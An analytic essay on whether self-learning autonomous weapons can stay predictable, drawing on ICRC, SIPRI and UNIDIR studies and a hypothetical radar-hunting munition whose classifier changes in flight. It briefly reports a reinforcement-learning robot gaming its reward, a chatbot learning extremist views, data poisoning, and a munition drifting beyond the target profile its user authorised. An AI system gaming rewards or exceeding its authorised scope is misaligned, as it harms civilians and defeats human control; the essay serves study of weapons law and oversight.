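# Predictability, reliability and understandability of self-learning autonomous weapons

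## What a self-learning weapon is, and what has to be predicted

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Landmines and some of the guns that defend warships against missiles fit that description. A self-learning autonomous weapon would also keep changing its own software, using data gathered in use, after its makers had tested it and an armed force had adopted it. Three organisations have studied how such changes would affect people's ability to foresee the weapon's behaviour: the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict; the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI); and UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. They do not all define "predictable" in the same way.

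### From activation to strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. Software compares the measurements with a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing the user wants to hit, and the weapon strikes if they match. The definition excludes a missile that locks on to a ship the launch crew has already chosen, and a drone whose only autonomous function is navigation.

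None of this requires artificial intelligence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes a landmine's whole program as one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) stresses how short the path from sensor to strike is. When software only advises a person, a false identification does harm if the person acts on it, but in an autonomous weapon it can lead directly to lethal force.

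A loitering munition, a more instructive case than a mine, is an expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive onto. Israel built one of the earliest, the Harpy, to destroy air-defence radars, drawing on its experience in the 1982 war in Lebanon. In a typical flight described by Boulanin and Verbruggen, people fix the search area before launch. The munition flies there by satellite navigation or along a stored route, switches on a seeker that picks up radar signals, and looks for a match. Stored rules can rank the targets, so that it looks for secondary ones if it cannot find the top-ranked ones. Most loitering munitions that find nothing destroy themselves. The Harpy NG, a later model of the Harpy, can stay in the air for nine hours.

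Someone who launches such a munition at noon knows the area, the time limit and the type of radar, but not which radar set will be transmitting at four o'clock, where it will be, or who will be next to it. Unlike a soldier aiming a rifle at a particular person, the user can only forecast what will set the weapon off. The ICRC treats this as the central difficulty with autonomous weapons. It arises even when the munition works properly, because the munition's purpose is to find things its user cannot yet locate.

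### Training, testing and freezing

In older weapons, people wrote the recognition rules by hand. Target-recognition software dates from the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it as checking whether a signature matches a template in a stored library. Machine learning replaces the hand-written rule with one that a computer derives from examples.

A hypothetical successor to the Harpy uses a learned classifier, which is software that sorts signals into types. Its engineers collect thousands of recordings of radar signals and label each one as air-defence, airport, weather or ship's navigation radar. The classifier takes in measurements of a signal, such as its frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "air-defence radar". The score depends on both the signal and the classifier's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. The parameters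 are arbitrary at the start, so the scores are worthless. A training program calculates how far the scores are from the correct labels, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, a weakness of this method, supervised learning, is that it assumes the training data are comprehensive and resemble the conditions of use. In defence, this assumption rarely holds, because recordings of enemy equipment are scarce and the enemy has good reason to send false signals.

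Next the engineers test the model on recordings that they kept out of the training. They count the air-defence radars it misses and, more worryingly, the civilian radars it scores highly. They also set a threshold, say 0.95, above which the munition attacks. If the results satisfy them, they freeze the model, which means that they stop the training program and fix the parameters for good. In symbols, the score is *s* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the signal and *w* stands for all the parameters together. In a frozen model *w* is constant, so the same measurements produce the same score in the laboratory and over the battlefield. (Software with a built-in random element is an exception, but Boulanin and Verbruggen call it rare in weapons and other safety-critical systems.)

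A frozen model can still behave unexpectedly, because on the battlefield it receives values of *x* that nobody tested. It is hard to work out what a large neural network has learned, and therefore hard to predict how it will treat a signal unlike any in its training data. For example, it might give a new model of weather radar a score of 0.97. But a frozen model's test results at least describe the software in use, whereas once *w* starts to change, they describe an earlier version.

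### How the classifier could change later

Radar classifiers eventually become less accurate because opponents modify their radars and buy new ones, so armed forces want to update them. Some ways of updating a classifier would let a person check much more before the next strike than others.

In the most conservative arrangement, engineers do the retraining. Recordings from missions go back to the manufacturer, where staff add them to the training data, train a new version, test it, freeze it and release it. The weapon never alters itself, and every munition is launched with a tested model. The US Navy's Aegis Combat System, which detects and tracks threats to warships and helps to choose the weapons to use against them, gets updates of roughly this kind. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) says that Aegis "learns from every mission" and describes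 how this happens. Mission data leave the ship, specialists at the company process them, and the results are used to update files of "weights", or parameters. One aim is to help the radar tell real threats from other tracks. The company says that the process now takes hours instead of weeks, and that it has automated much of the testing.

Learning between missions would take the engineers out of that loop. Some larger loitering munitions may be able to return to base if they find no target. Suppose ours does, and its own software retrains the classifier overnight on the day's signals. In the morning it takes off with different parameters. Somebody could rerun the tests before launch, but the technology doesn't require it. Lockheed Martin and the Navy are moving some way in this direction with a plan to process Aegis data on board the ship, which the company expects to bring learning close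 to real time. This work was still in progress as of April 2026. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reports, from a speech by the Navy secretary, that the Navy is also deploying a Data Edge Collection Kit, which gathers operational data at sea so that AI models can be retrained quickly. Those models support operations in general, which covers far more than weapons that select their own targets.

Learning after activation removes the pause as well. Three hours into its flight, the munition picks up an unfamiliar signal close to other signals that it scores as hostile, and its software adjusts its parameters to score signals of the new kind higher. Two hours later it passes a harbour radar with similar pulses. At launch that radar would have scored 0.90, and the munition would have flown on. Now it scores 0.96, which is high enough for the munition to attack. The munition is still following the order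 given at noon to attack air-defence radars, but its software now counts a different set of signals as such radars, and the person who gave the order has no way of knowing this. Boulanin and Verbruggen had this sort of case in mind when they warned that a system deployed without freezing its learning algorithm might learn something it was never intended to learn.

A munition's launch clearly separates these last two cases. But a ship's air-defence system may stay switched on for days. If it also updated itself almost continuously, learning between missions would gradually become learning after activation without anyone deciding that it should.

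### The legal duties that depend on foresight

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people. In the ICRC's reading, commanders must judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must do so before activating it, because nobody intervenes afterwards. States disagree about exactly when an "attack" begins, but the ICRC puts it at activation. On that view, the user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for any change in circumstances they could reasonably foresee.

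The rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives. A radar-hunting munition is among the easiest autonomous weapons to use in compliance with this rule, because a military radar is a military objective by its nature and remains one. A civilian truck used by soldiers, by contrast, is a lawful target only while they are using it. The user of a radar-hunting munition must still know what else could match its target profile. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing which objects, other than the intended ones, could trigger it.

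Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker therefore has to predict both the harm and the advantage. When loitering weapons are sent against radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system, the advantage is perhaps easier to predict, because the ICRC accepts that the attacker may weigh each strike in light of the whole assault. The civilian harm depends on whether the radar turns out to be on a bare hill or beside a block of flats.

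The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The duty also affects the choice of weapon. The original Harpy operates fully autonomously once it is in the air. The Harpy NG has a second mode in which, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, an operator can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. In some circumstances, the law may require a commander to prefer the weapon that allows this.

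Customary law also bans any weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective, and any weapon whose effects nobody can keep within the limits the law sets. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check each new weapon against this ban and the rest of international law before it is used in any attack. The ICRC holds that they must check again whenever machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. In principle, there is time to do this after an overnight update, but not after an update during a flight. This is partly why the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

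### What armed forces use now

Most autonomous weapons in service differ greatly from the hypothetical munition. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and that an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them. Mines are the main exception. Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed 381 military systems in 2017 and found 49 that could engage targets without a person's direct involvement, mainly defences against incoming projectiles. Only four loitering munitions in operation could find, track and attack a target entirely by themselves. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental, and target-recognition software could not learn new signatures once deployed.

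The part about machine learning is out of date. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that a growing number of deployed weapon systems now contain machine learning, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines, although conventional autonomous weapons are still typically rule-based and non-adaptive. McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both field drones that use AI to recognise targets and steer towards them, but that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones has not yet arrived. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of the Ukrainian side by the think tank CSIS, also treats fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight of target engagement as critical.

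New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. The test reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed in August. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, relay a New York Times report about a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and an AI system picked the exact point to hit during the approach, probably some propane tanks.

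None of these accounts involves software that changed between activation and strike. A drone can carry a very large neural network with every parameter frozen, so the labels "AI-enabled" and "fully autonomous" in a news report don't show whether a weapon learns after activation. Open sources show no confirmed case of one that does, but that is fairly weak evidence that none exists. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials have repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons have gone through the US review for autonomous systems. An observer on the ground also could not tell a frozen classifier from a changing one by watching the munition dive.

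So for now, the self-learning weapon is something to reason about in advance, and it raises two questions. The first is why learning after fielding should be treated as a separate threat, when frozen models already behave in ways their makers did not foresee. The second is whether, if it is a separate threat, limits fixed beforehand on what may change, how far, when, from what data and after what checks could keep such a weapon predictable enough to use.

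## How the ICRC and SIPRI separate failing rarely from behaving foreseeably

Frozen models already behave in ways their makers did not foresee, so anyone who treats learning after fielding as a further threat needs a way to distinguish between kinds of surprise. The ICRC and SIPRI worked towards one in two linked studies. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws on further research and a meeting the ICRC held in Geneva in June 2018. There, independent experts in robotics and AI, including people from universities, the AI company DeepMind and UNIDIR, discussed what civilian experience with autonomous machines could teach about controlling weapons. The report's conclusions are the ICRC's own. Neil Davison prepared it and also worked on the second study, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), which SIPRI and the ICRC published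 jointly. It turned the same ideas into practical controls.

### Reliability and the two senses of predictability

For the ICRC, reliability is in effect a measure of how often a system fails. Predictability is knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects that will result. The ICRC uses the word in two senses. In the broad sense, predictability means knowing the outcome of activating the weapon. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which the weapon carries out its task. (UNIDIR's categories, published in 2020, divide the subject differently.)

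An anti-personnel landmine can be both reliable and predictable in the narrow sense. It may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it, and anyone can state the rule it follows. But nobody knows who will step on it, or when. The ICRC attributes the indiscriminate effects of these mines, which led states to prohibit them by treaty in 1997, to this unpredictability of outcome. Likewise, a radar-hunting munition might find every radar of the specified type and attack nothing else, and its user still could not foresee the outcome.

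A weapon can also be predictable without being reliable. Suppose one in five missiles of some type fails to explode, and the rest hit the building the crew chose. The crew knows fairly well what to expect and can fire more missiles to make up for the failures.

The hypothetical radar munition attacks when its score, *f*(*x*, *w*), reaches 0.95. To forecast a strike, the user would need to know which signals *x* the munition will pick up, how the software scores them, and what the parameters *w* will be at that moment. No improvement in the software would let the user know the signals in advance. This is why the ICRC holds that every autonomous weapon, because it is triggered by its surroundings, is unpredictable in the broad sense. The user can easily know the scoring if the software compares signals with a stored library, but not if it is a neural network, so machine learning adds unpredictability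 in the narrow sense. If the weapon keeps learning after activation, the parameters are unknown as well.

All weapons are arguably unpredictable in the broad sense. An artillery crew, for example, cannot be sure who will walk past the target while the shell is in the air. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the "fog of war" affects ordinary weapons too, but they see a fundamental difference because the artillery crew chose the target, the time and the place. That seems right. But if every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the broad sense, that fact alone cannot separate acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, and the ICRC's later proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons would cover all of them. The ICRC does recognise degrees of unpredictability. An aircraft's autopilot is much easier to predict than a self-driving car because the air is simpler than a street, and limits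 on time and area make any autonomous system more predictable.

The ICRC's definition of reliability also seems to conflict with its examples. It counts a weapon as reliable if it works as intended without malfunctions "or unintended effects", which makes reliability depend partly on outcomes. A mine that kills a farmer has presumably had an unintended effect, yet the ICRC's example allows that the mine may be highly reliable. The examples make sense only if reliability means freedom from malfunction.

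This ambiguity matters for a learning weapon. The harbour radar would have scored 0.90 at launch but scored 0.96 five hours later. The seeker worked, the learning program adjusted the parameters as its engineers had written it to, and the warhead exploded on the radar. A log of malfunctions would record a successful flight, although the munition had hit something its user never meant to attack. Blanchard and Bruun define reliability as functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment. They add that AI can fail in ways that users can barely perceive, sometimes until it has done significant harm. If an armed force counted only visible breakdowns and missed targets, learning might improve its munitions' record while making their strikes harder to foresee.

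### What tests can show

The ICRC regards test results as estimates, even for a system that never changes. Engineers cannot try every input or know what percentage of the possible outputs they have covered. Simulation lets them try more scenarios, but they have to know which ones are critical, and the simulation itself needs testing. If a car's software labels an object "94% pedestrian", it is unclear what the figure implies about the car's predictability, or whether 99.9% would be good enough. War makes all this harder. Researchers have used small stickers to make image-recognition software of the kind used in self-driving cars mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and the ICRC expects enemies to attempt such tricks constantly.

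The ICRC says little about systems that learn in use. It notes that developers usually freeze a model before deploying it, because combining training and use leads to more errors, and that a model that keeps learning is even less predictable. Its only example is a Microsoft chatbot that began to express extremist views soon after its release in 2016. A single chatbot is weak evidence about weapons, but it illustrates a danger that a frozen model avoids, since it learned from material that members of the public had fed it.

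A munition that learned over enemy territory would get much of its training data from the enemy. Blanchard and Bruun list data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading data for an AI system to learn from, among the known weaknesses of military AI. A decoy transmitter might cause a frozen munition to dive at it. A series of decoys could also change how a learning munition scored other signals, and so affect what it attacked for the rest of the flight.

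In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward defined by its developer. The ICRC compares the process to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. You can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not what route it will take or when it will arrive. In one experiment, developers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground, and it learned to flip over and walk on its elbows.

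The surprises in these cases come from training. As the ICRC describes it, the software develops a strategy in a training environment, usually a simulation, and then applies it in use. Engineers could freeze the strategy and test it, and they would presumably notice if a robot walked on its elbows. So the discussion of reinforcement learning mainly supports the ICRC's claim that machine learning is hard to understand. It would be more relevant to learning after fielding if a munition kept earning rewards in flight. If it were rewarded for each transmitter that fell silent, for instance, it might come to treat more and more kinds of transmitter as hostile. The ICRC dismisses as speculative the idea that such a system would start setting its own goals. The munition could hit the harbour radar without doing so, because it would still be carrying out its assigned task.

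Two years earlier, in 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen had explained more exactly how learning affects testing. Engineers can use formal methods to prove mathematically that software meets its specification in every case, or they can run it on a sample of cases and infer the rest. Both become harder as the number of possible inputs and internal states grows. Learning during use adds a separate problem because it partly reprograms the system. Somebody has to evaluate the system's performance and correctness again each time it learns something, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found no reliable method for doing so. If our munition updated itself every ten minutes during a nine-hour flight, it would go through more than fifty sets of parameters, and the engineers would have tested only the first.

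Learning between missions leaves time for new tests, but armed forces do not always wait for good results. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the US Air Force deployed the Predator drone although it had failed its operational tests. They also write that learning in use could make systems significantly more adaptable. A classifier that does not learn in use cannot adjust when the enemy changes its radars during a campaign. They recommend that states clarify the difference between learning before and after deployment in their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

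### Two meanings of "unpredictable by design"

Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways in which autonomous weapons make IHL difficult to apply. The weapons act on measurements, but applying IHL requires value judgements, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. They also act some time after people activate them, when the situation may have changed. The third difficulty, the report's "predictability challenge", is that people can limit a weapon's effects, as IHL requires, only if they can reasonably foresee them. People may be unable to foresee the effects even of a weapon that follows fixed rules, because the same action has different effects in different surroundings.

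Boulanin and colleagues then single out weapons that, once activated, use machine learning to adapt how they select and attack targets. They note that these "have been called 'unpredictable by design'". They leave open whether a user could be reasonably certain how such a weapon would function, and so be able to limit its effects.

In their discussion of ethics, the ICRC and SIPRI apply the same label more widely, as the ICRC had already done in 2019. It there covers AI software, especially machine learning, that works as a "black box", meaning that its process is neither predictable nor explainable. Such software need not change after its release. But a munition can be opaque or changeable without being both. As the ICRC explains, some machine-learning systems store what they learn in a structure that a person can examine, at least in principle, whereas a neural network produces output without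 reasons. A munition could therefore learn by adding entries to a readable library of signals.

| Radar munition | Can engineers read its targeting rule? | Did they test the rule it uses at the moment of the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal library | Yes | Yes |
| Library that adds signals in flight | Yes, if a data link sends them the new entries | No |
| Frozen neural network | Hardly | Yes |
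| Neural network that learns in flight | Hardly | No |

Opacity alone does not make a weapon unpredictable by design. If the software is frozen, a thousand trials all test the same network, so engineers can measure how often it mistakes a civilian radar for a military one in conditions like those of the tests, even if they have no idea why it does so. That error rate may no longer hold once the network learns in flight, which is the best reason for treating learning after fielding as a separate threat. The case against learning weapons is therefore not just a case against neural networks. Using the label "unpredictable by design" so widely also hides a possible remedy, which is to have engineers inspect each new library entry. They can do this without any advance in explaining neural networks, provided they have a data link and enough time.

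Boulanin and colleagues also see the user's ignorance as an ethical problem. They argue that an autonomous weapon distances the decision to use force from its consequences in time, space and understanding. They call the distance in understanding "cognitive distancing", meaning that the user does not know whom or what the weapon will attack, where or when. This distance generally grows with the length of the operation and the size of the area. Opaque software increases it further, which they consider fundamentally problematic. Cognitive distancing is separate from physical remoteness, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone may be very far from the target but still chooses it. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has a looser connection to what follows, and Boulanin and colleagues worry that this person may feel less responsible and shift the responsibility to the machine.

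The ICRC and SIPRI do not apply the idea separately to weapons that learn, but it fits them well. During a long flight, the user becomes less able to predict what a munition with fixed software will do, because the situation below changes. For example, a ship may leave port, or a family may move into an empty house. A learning munition's software also changes during the flight, and watching the ground more closely cannot make up for that.

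### Three kinds of control, tried on the radar munition

Boulanin and colleagues ask that users have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and that the use of force reflect the users' judgement and intent. They do not require perfect foresight, which they consider technically impossible. They propose controls on the weapon's parameters of use (limits on what it may attack, where and for how long), controls on the environment, and controls through human-machine interaction. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, participants applied these controls to fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every case, and where one kind of control was weak, the others had to be stronger.

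The report recommends the three kinds of control partly because they do not depend on any particular technology, so they should work for both present and future weapons. The radar munition is a good test of that claim.

The most important parameter is the target profile. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes assume that everything matching the profile will be a lawful target, provided the profile is limited to objects that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles, and the user is reasonably certain that this will stay true throughout the operation. A munition that hunts air-defence radars and no longer learns comes close to meeting these conditions, if its tests went well. When the munition learns in flight, its target profile changes. The harbour radar, still civilian, is outside the profile at noon but inside it by five o'clock. The user's assumption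 is then false, even though the condition about the nature of the targets still holds.

Limits on area and time work much better. If the munition must stay within a box twenty kilometres across and destroy itself after an hour, nothing it learns can carry it to a port fifty kilometres away. A shorter flight also helps by allowing fewer learning updates. A no-strike list of schools and hospitals also holds whatever the munition learns, but it protects only places that somebody knew about and listed. The warhead's size is fixed too, which limits the harm from a strike but doesn't affect the choice of target. The learning program must not be able to alter any limit that depends on software. In the munition described so far, it adjusts only the classifier's parameters.

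Learning undermines some fail-safe mechanisms but not others. A mechanism that destroys the munition when it crosses a boundary works whatever the classifier has learned. The ICRC also mentions mechanisms that shut a system down when it malfunctions or enters an unknown environment. Learning would not trip a malfunction detector, because it is not a malfunction. A detector of unfamiliar signals would stop a frozen munition when it picked up the strange transmission three hours into its flight, but a learning munition's software would learn from that transmission. The detector can still raise the alarm if it compares each signal with the original training data, but each update makes an alarm less likely if it compares signals with everything the munition has encountered so far.

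Controls on the environment can be the strongest kind. Suppose a navy closes an area of sea, warns ships and aircraft to stay out, and makes sure that they do. The munition's target profile could then change greatly without endangering civilians, because none would be there, though the navy's own ships would still be at risk. Boulanin and colleagues also describe a more selective measure, removing the civilian objects that might match the target profile. This works only if the profile is fixed. A planner who knew that the harbour radar scored 0.90 would see no need to have it switched off. On land, either measure may be impossible, since an armed force can hardly clear civilians from territory its enemy holds. Fences and warning signs around minefields, a much simpler measure of this kind, proved ineffective.

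Supervising the weapon is difficult even when its software never changes. The US Patriot air-defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, and the commander in charge described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula under which running unmanned vehicles safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A single munition would therefore need three people and a salvo of twenty would need forty-one. The enemy may also jam the data link, leaving the weapon unsupervised.

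If the link holds, an abort button works as well on a munition that is still learning as on one whose learning is frozen, but it is difficult to know when to press it. The ICRC points out that supervision requires knowledge of how the system will behave in the near future, so that the operator can judge when to step in. Boulanin and colleagues want operators to learn from experience when they can trust the machine, but after an update in flight, that experience is of an earlier version. The operator's decision then depends on what they can see. A camera picture of a harbour gives them grounds to call off the dive, whatever the classifier has learned, while an icon labelled "air-defence radar, 0.96" only repeats the classifier's mistake.

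The report's claim that its controls will suit future weapons is therefore true of only some of the controls. When the software changes, limits on place, time and explosive force still work, and so do a cleared area and a supervisor with an independent view of the target. The target profile, the selective removal of civilian objects and the operator's sense of when to trust the weapon all depend on it still recognising what it recognised in testing. Boulanin and colleagues would presumably reply that the stronger controls must then make up for the weaker ones. They might do so well enough in a closed area of sea to give a user reasonable certainty about the effects, but it is hard to see how they could along a coast with working ports unless a person checked each target.

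### Better technology or a limit in law

The experts at the Stockholm workshop disagreed about what such controls are for. Some saw them as a response to current technology. They thought designers may one day overcome all three difficulties with IHL, and that the more sophisticated a weapon becomes, the less its user will need to control it during an attack. Boulanin and colleagues illustrate this view with the work of the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. Others held that IHL itself limits autonomy, and that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make the judgements about context and value themselves, however capable the weapon is. The report links this position to Maya Brehm's work. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

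The report does not discuss how either group would view a weapon that learns after activation. Such a weapon should be an awkward case for those who put their faith in technology. Learning is one of the more promising ways to help a weapon cope with changing circumstances, which is the kind of progress they expect, but it also undermines the test results that would justify giving the weapon more freedom. They could still argue that this is an engineering problem. If designers could prove that no update would add a civilian radar to the target profile, most of the objection based on predictability would disappear.

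For those who see a limit in the law, such a proof would help but would not settle the matter. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as carrying out general targeting decisions that people made in advance. With a frozen munition, somebody decided before launch which kinds of signal count as an air-defence radar, and the munition applies that decision to whatever it finds. Once a munition has changed its own profile, it applies a general decision that nobody made. This would be true even if it now distinguished military radars from civilian ones better than it did at noon.

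## UNIDIR's 2020 study: technical predictability, operational predictability and understanding

If a munition gets better over an afternoon at distinguishing military radars from civilian ones, it becomes more reliable, but its user knows less about what it will do next. The word "predictable" doesn't distinguish between these changes. Arthur Holland Michel, a UNIDIR researcher, proposed more precise terms in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which UNIDIR published on 22 September 2020, during a week of CCW talks in Geneva. According to *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for the study, predictability and understandability were central to the debate on military AI, but it was still unclear what either meant for an intelligent system. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) later summarised the findings for diplomats in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, along with UNIDIR's other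 work on the subject.

### What there is to predict

Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. If the radar munition finds 95 of every 100 air-defence radars on the test range and about 95 in its first campaign, it is technically predictable. A munition that finds 60 in testing and still finds 60 in use is also technically predictable, even though it is a poor weapon.

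Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's individual actions on a particular mission. Holland Michel's example is a drone that flies itself through a cave. The drone may work flawlessly, as it did in every earlier cave, but the people who launch it can't say when it will turn left because they don't know where the passages fork or where the roof has fallen in. They are sending it largely because they don't know the layout. Some operational unpredictability is therefore inherent in autonomous systems, however well they are engineered.

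Predictability of effects is how far people can foresee the outcome, which depends on the system, the mission and the surroundings. For the cave drone, this can be high even though operational predictability is low, because people who can't predict its route still know they will end up with either a map or a lost drone. If the drone carries a warhead and looks for people to attack, the unknown route matters much more because it determines who gets hurt.

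The definition of technical predictability allows a system's performance to be compared with testing, earlier use or the training data. The first two comparisons give much the same result for a frozen model if conditions stay the same, but they can differ for a model that learns. Suppose the munition retrains itself after every flight and loses half a percentage point of its detection rate each time. A comparison with the previous flight would show almost no change, but after twenty flights the munition would find only 85 radars in 100, down from 95. An armed force monitoring such a weapon would have to decide which earlier version to compare it with, because it could miss the decline altogether if it always used the latest one.

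### Two munitions that fail once in 100 uses

A very reliable system can still fail unpredictably, because a failure rate measures only how often the system fails, not what the failures are, when they happen or whether they have anything in common.

Imagine two kinds of radar munition, each of which fails once in 100 uses. Munition A fails only when its search area contains a certain model of weather radar, which it always attacks because the radar's pulses resemble those of an air-defence set. One search area in 100 contains such a radar. The staff planning an attack can look up where the weather radars are and keep A away from them, which reduces its failure rate to zero without any change to the software.

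No one has found anything in common among Munition B's failures. It dived once each at a ferry's navigation radar, a television mast and an empty field. The planners know that about one flight in 100 will go wrong, but they have no list to check and no reason to prefer one search area to another.

More testing helps less with B than one might expect. Suppose engineers fly each munition 1,000 times and see ten failures from each. A's ten are all alike, whereas B's are all different. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will produce something never seen before is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. This is 0 in 1,000 for A and 10 in 1,000, or 1%, for B, which is B's entire failure rate. The engineers should therefore expect B's eleventh failure to be new as well, so their record of the first ten is nearly useless for anticipating it.

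Learning could turn A into something like B. Suppose A's software retrains itself and stops confusing weather radars with military ones, but makes scattered new errors in one flight out of 200. It now fails half as often, but planners can no longer use their list of weather radars to protect people. An acceptance test that measured only the failure rate would pass this update. Whether a commander should welcome it depends on the mission. Fewer failures probably matter more far out at sea, but along an inhabited coast the commander might well prefer the old fault, which the staff knew how to avoid.

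*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* reaches a similar view by refining the idea of reliability. It argues that people should judge a weapon's reliability only for a given task and a particular user, not in general. Munition A, for example, is very reliable for planners who have a current map of weather radars, but for planners without one it fails once in 100 flights, and they cannot tell beforehand which flight will fail.

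### What governs predictability

Holland Michel counts a system's capacity for self-learning and its surroundings among the factors that determine its predictability. A munition over empty desert detects few signals, whereas one over a busy coast detects hundreds, some of which will be new to it. Spazian and colleagues, drawing partly on the 2020 study, also point to hidden interactions among a system's own parts and between it and other systems, such as other members of a swarm. These interactions can create unintended feedback loops, and machine learning may make them more likely.

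Self-learning makes the other factors worse. Suppose five unfamiliar transmitters stand along a coast and the munition learns from each one the first time it detects it. It may detect any number of the five, in any order, which makes 326 possible sequences, including the one in which it detects none. Each sequence could leave the classifier with slightly different parameters. Twenty munitions that took off with identical software could have twenty different versions by the time they land or dive. To predict what one of them would do at its last transmitter, its user would have to know which others it had already detected and in what order. A frozen munition's score for the last transmitter doesn't depend on those earlier detections.

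If the munitions also share what they learn, they can reinforce each other's errors. For example, one munition might wrongly raise its hostility score for a harbour radar and pass the change on. A second munition then scores a similar radar as hostile, and the first treats this as confirmation. No single munition has malfunctioned, and engineers who tested one munition on its own would not have seen the effect.

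### Understanding belongs to a person

Understandability is how far a particular person can grasp what a system does and why. It depends on the software, the interface, and the person's training, experience and workload. The engineer who trained the classifier may understand it fairly well. A lieutenant who took a two-day course on it understands it less well, and even less at four in the morning while watching six munitions at once. Calling a munition "understandable" therefore means very little without specifying who has to understand it.

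Ioana Puscas (2022), also at UNIDIR, recalls in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* how the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The overcomplicated display of the ship's Aegis combat system gave the crew the false impression that the airliner was descending towards them. They took it for a fighter, and they trusted the system too much to question the identification. This did not require software that learns, but it shows that a crew can misunderstand a system that its designers understand well.

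Puscas uses a standard division of situational awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator watching the learning munition might manage the first two, seeing its position and a new signal on the screen and realising that the signal comes from a harbour. The third step requires a mental model of how the munition treats such signals, and an update in flight can make this model out of date. Puscas argues that people who work with systems that keep learning need to understand how those systems are likely to change, and that armed forces will have to develop additional training for these people. Displays that explain the AI's reasoning can help, but they also add complexity, which may weaken the control they are meant to support.

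Holland Michel holds that understanding depends on the person as well as the system, whereas much talk of "black boxes" treats opacity as a feature of software alone. If a crew does not understand an updated munition, its armed force can therefore simplify the software, improve the screen, reduce the workload or retrain the crew. Retesting the munition would not by itself improve the crew's understanding.

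### How the properties come apart

The cave drone is technically predictable but operationally unpredictable. The reverse is rarer, but a ship's defensive gun could be an example. Suppose it fires at any object that approaches faster than a set speed within a set distance. The crew can say exactly when it will fire, so it is operationally predictable. But its software tracks targets badly in heavy seas, where it hits perhaps six targets in ten instead of the nine in ten it hit in trials, which makes it technically unpredictable.

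A system can also be predictable to someone who does not understand it. A crew that has watched a frozen munition make 500 practice flights over the same range may know which decoys it will attack without knowing why. Conversely, the programmer of the cave drone may understand every line of its code and still be unable to say which way it will turn. Understanding a system usually helps people predict it, and vice versa. The crew's knowledge is more fragile, though, because they cannot use it to work out what the munition would do over a different range.

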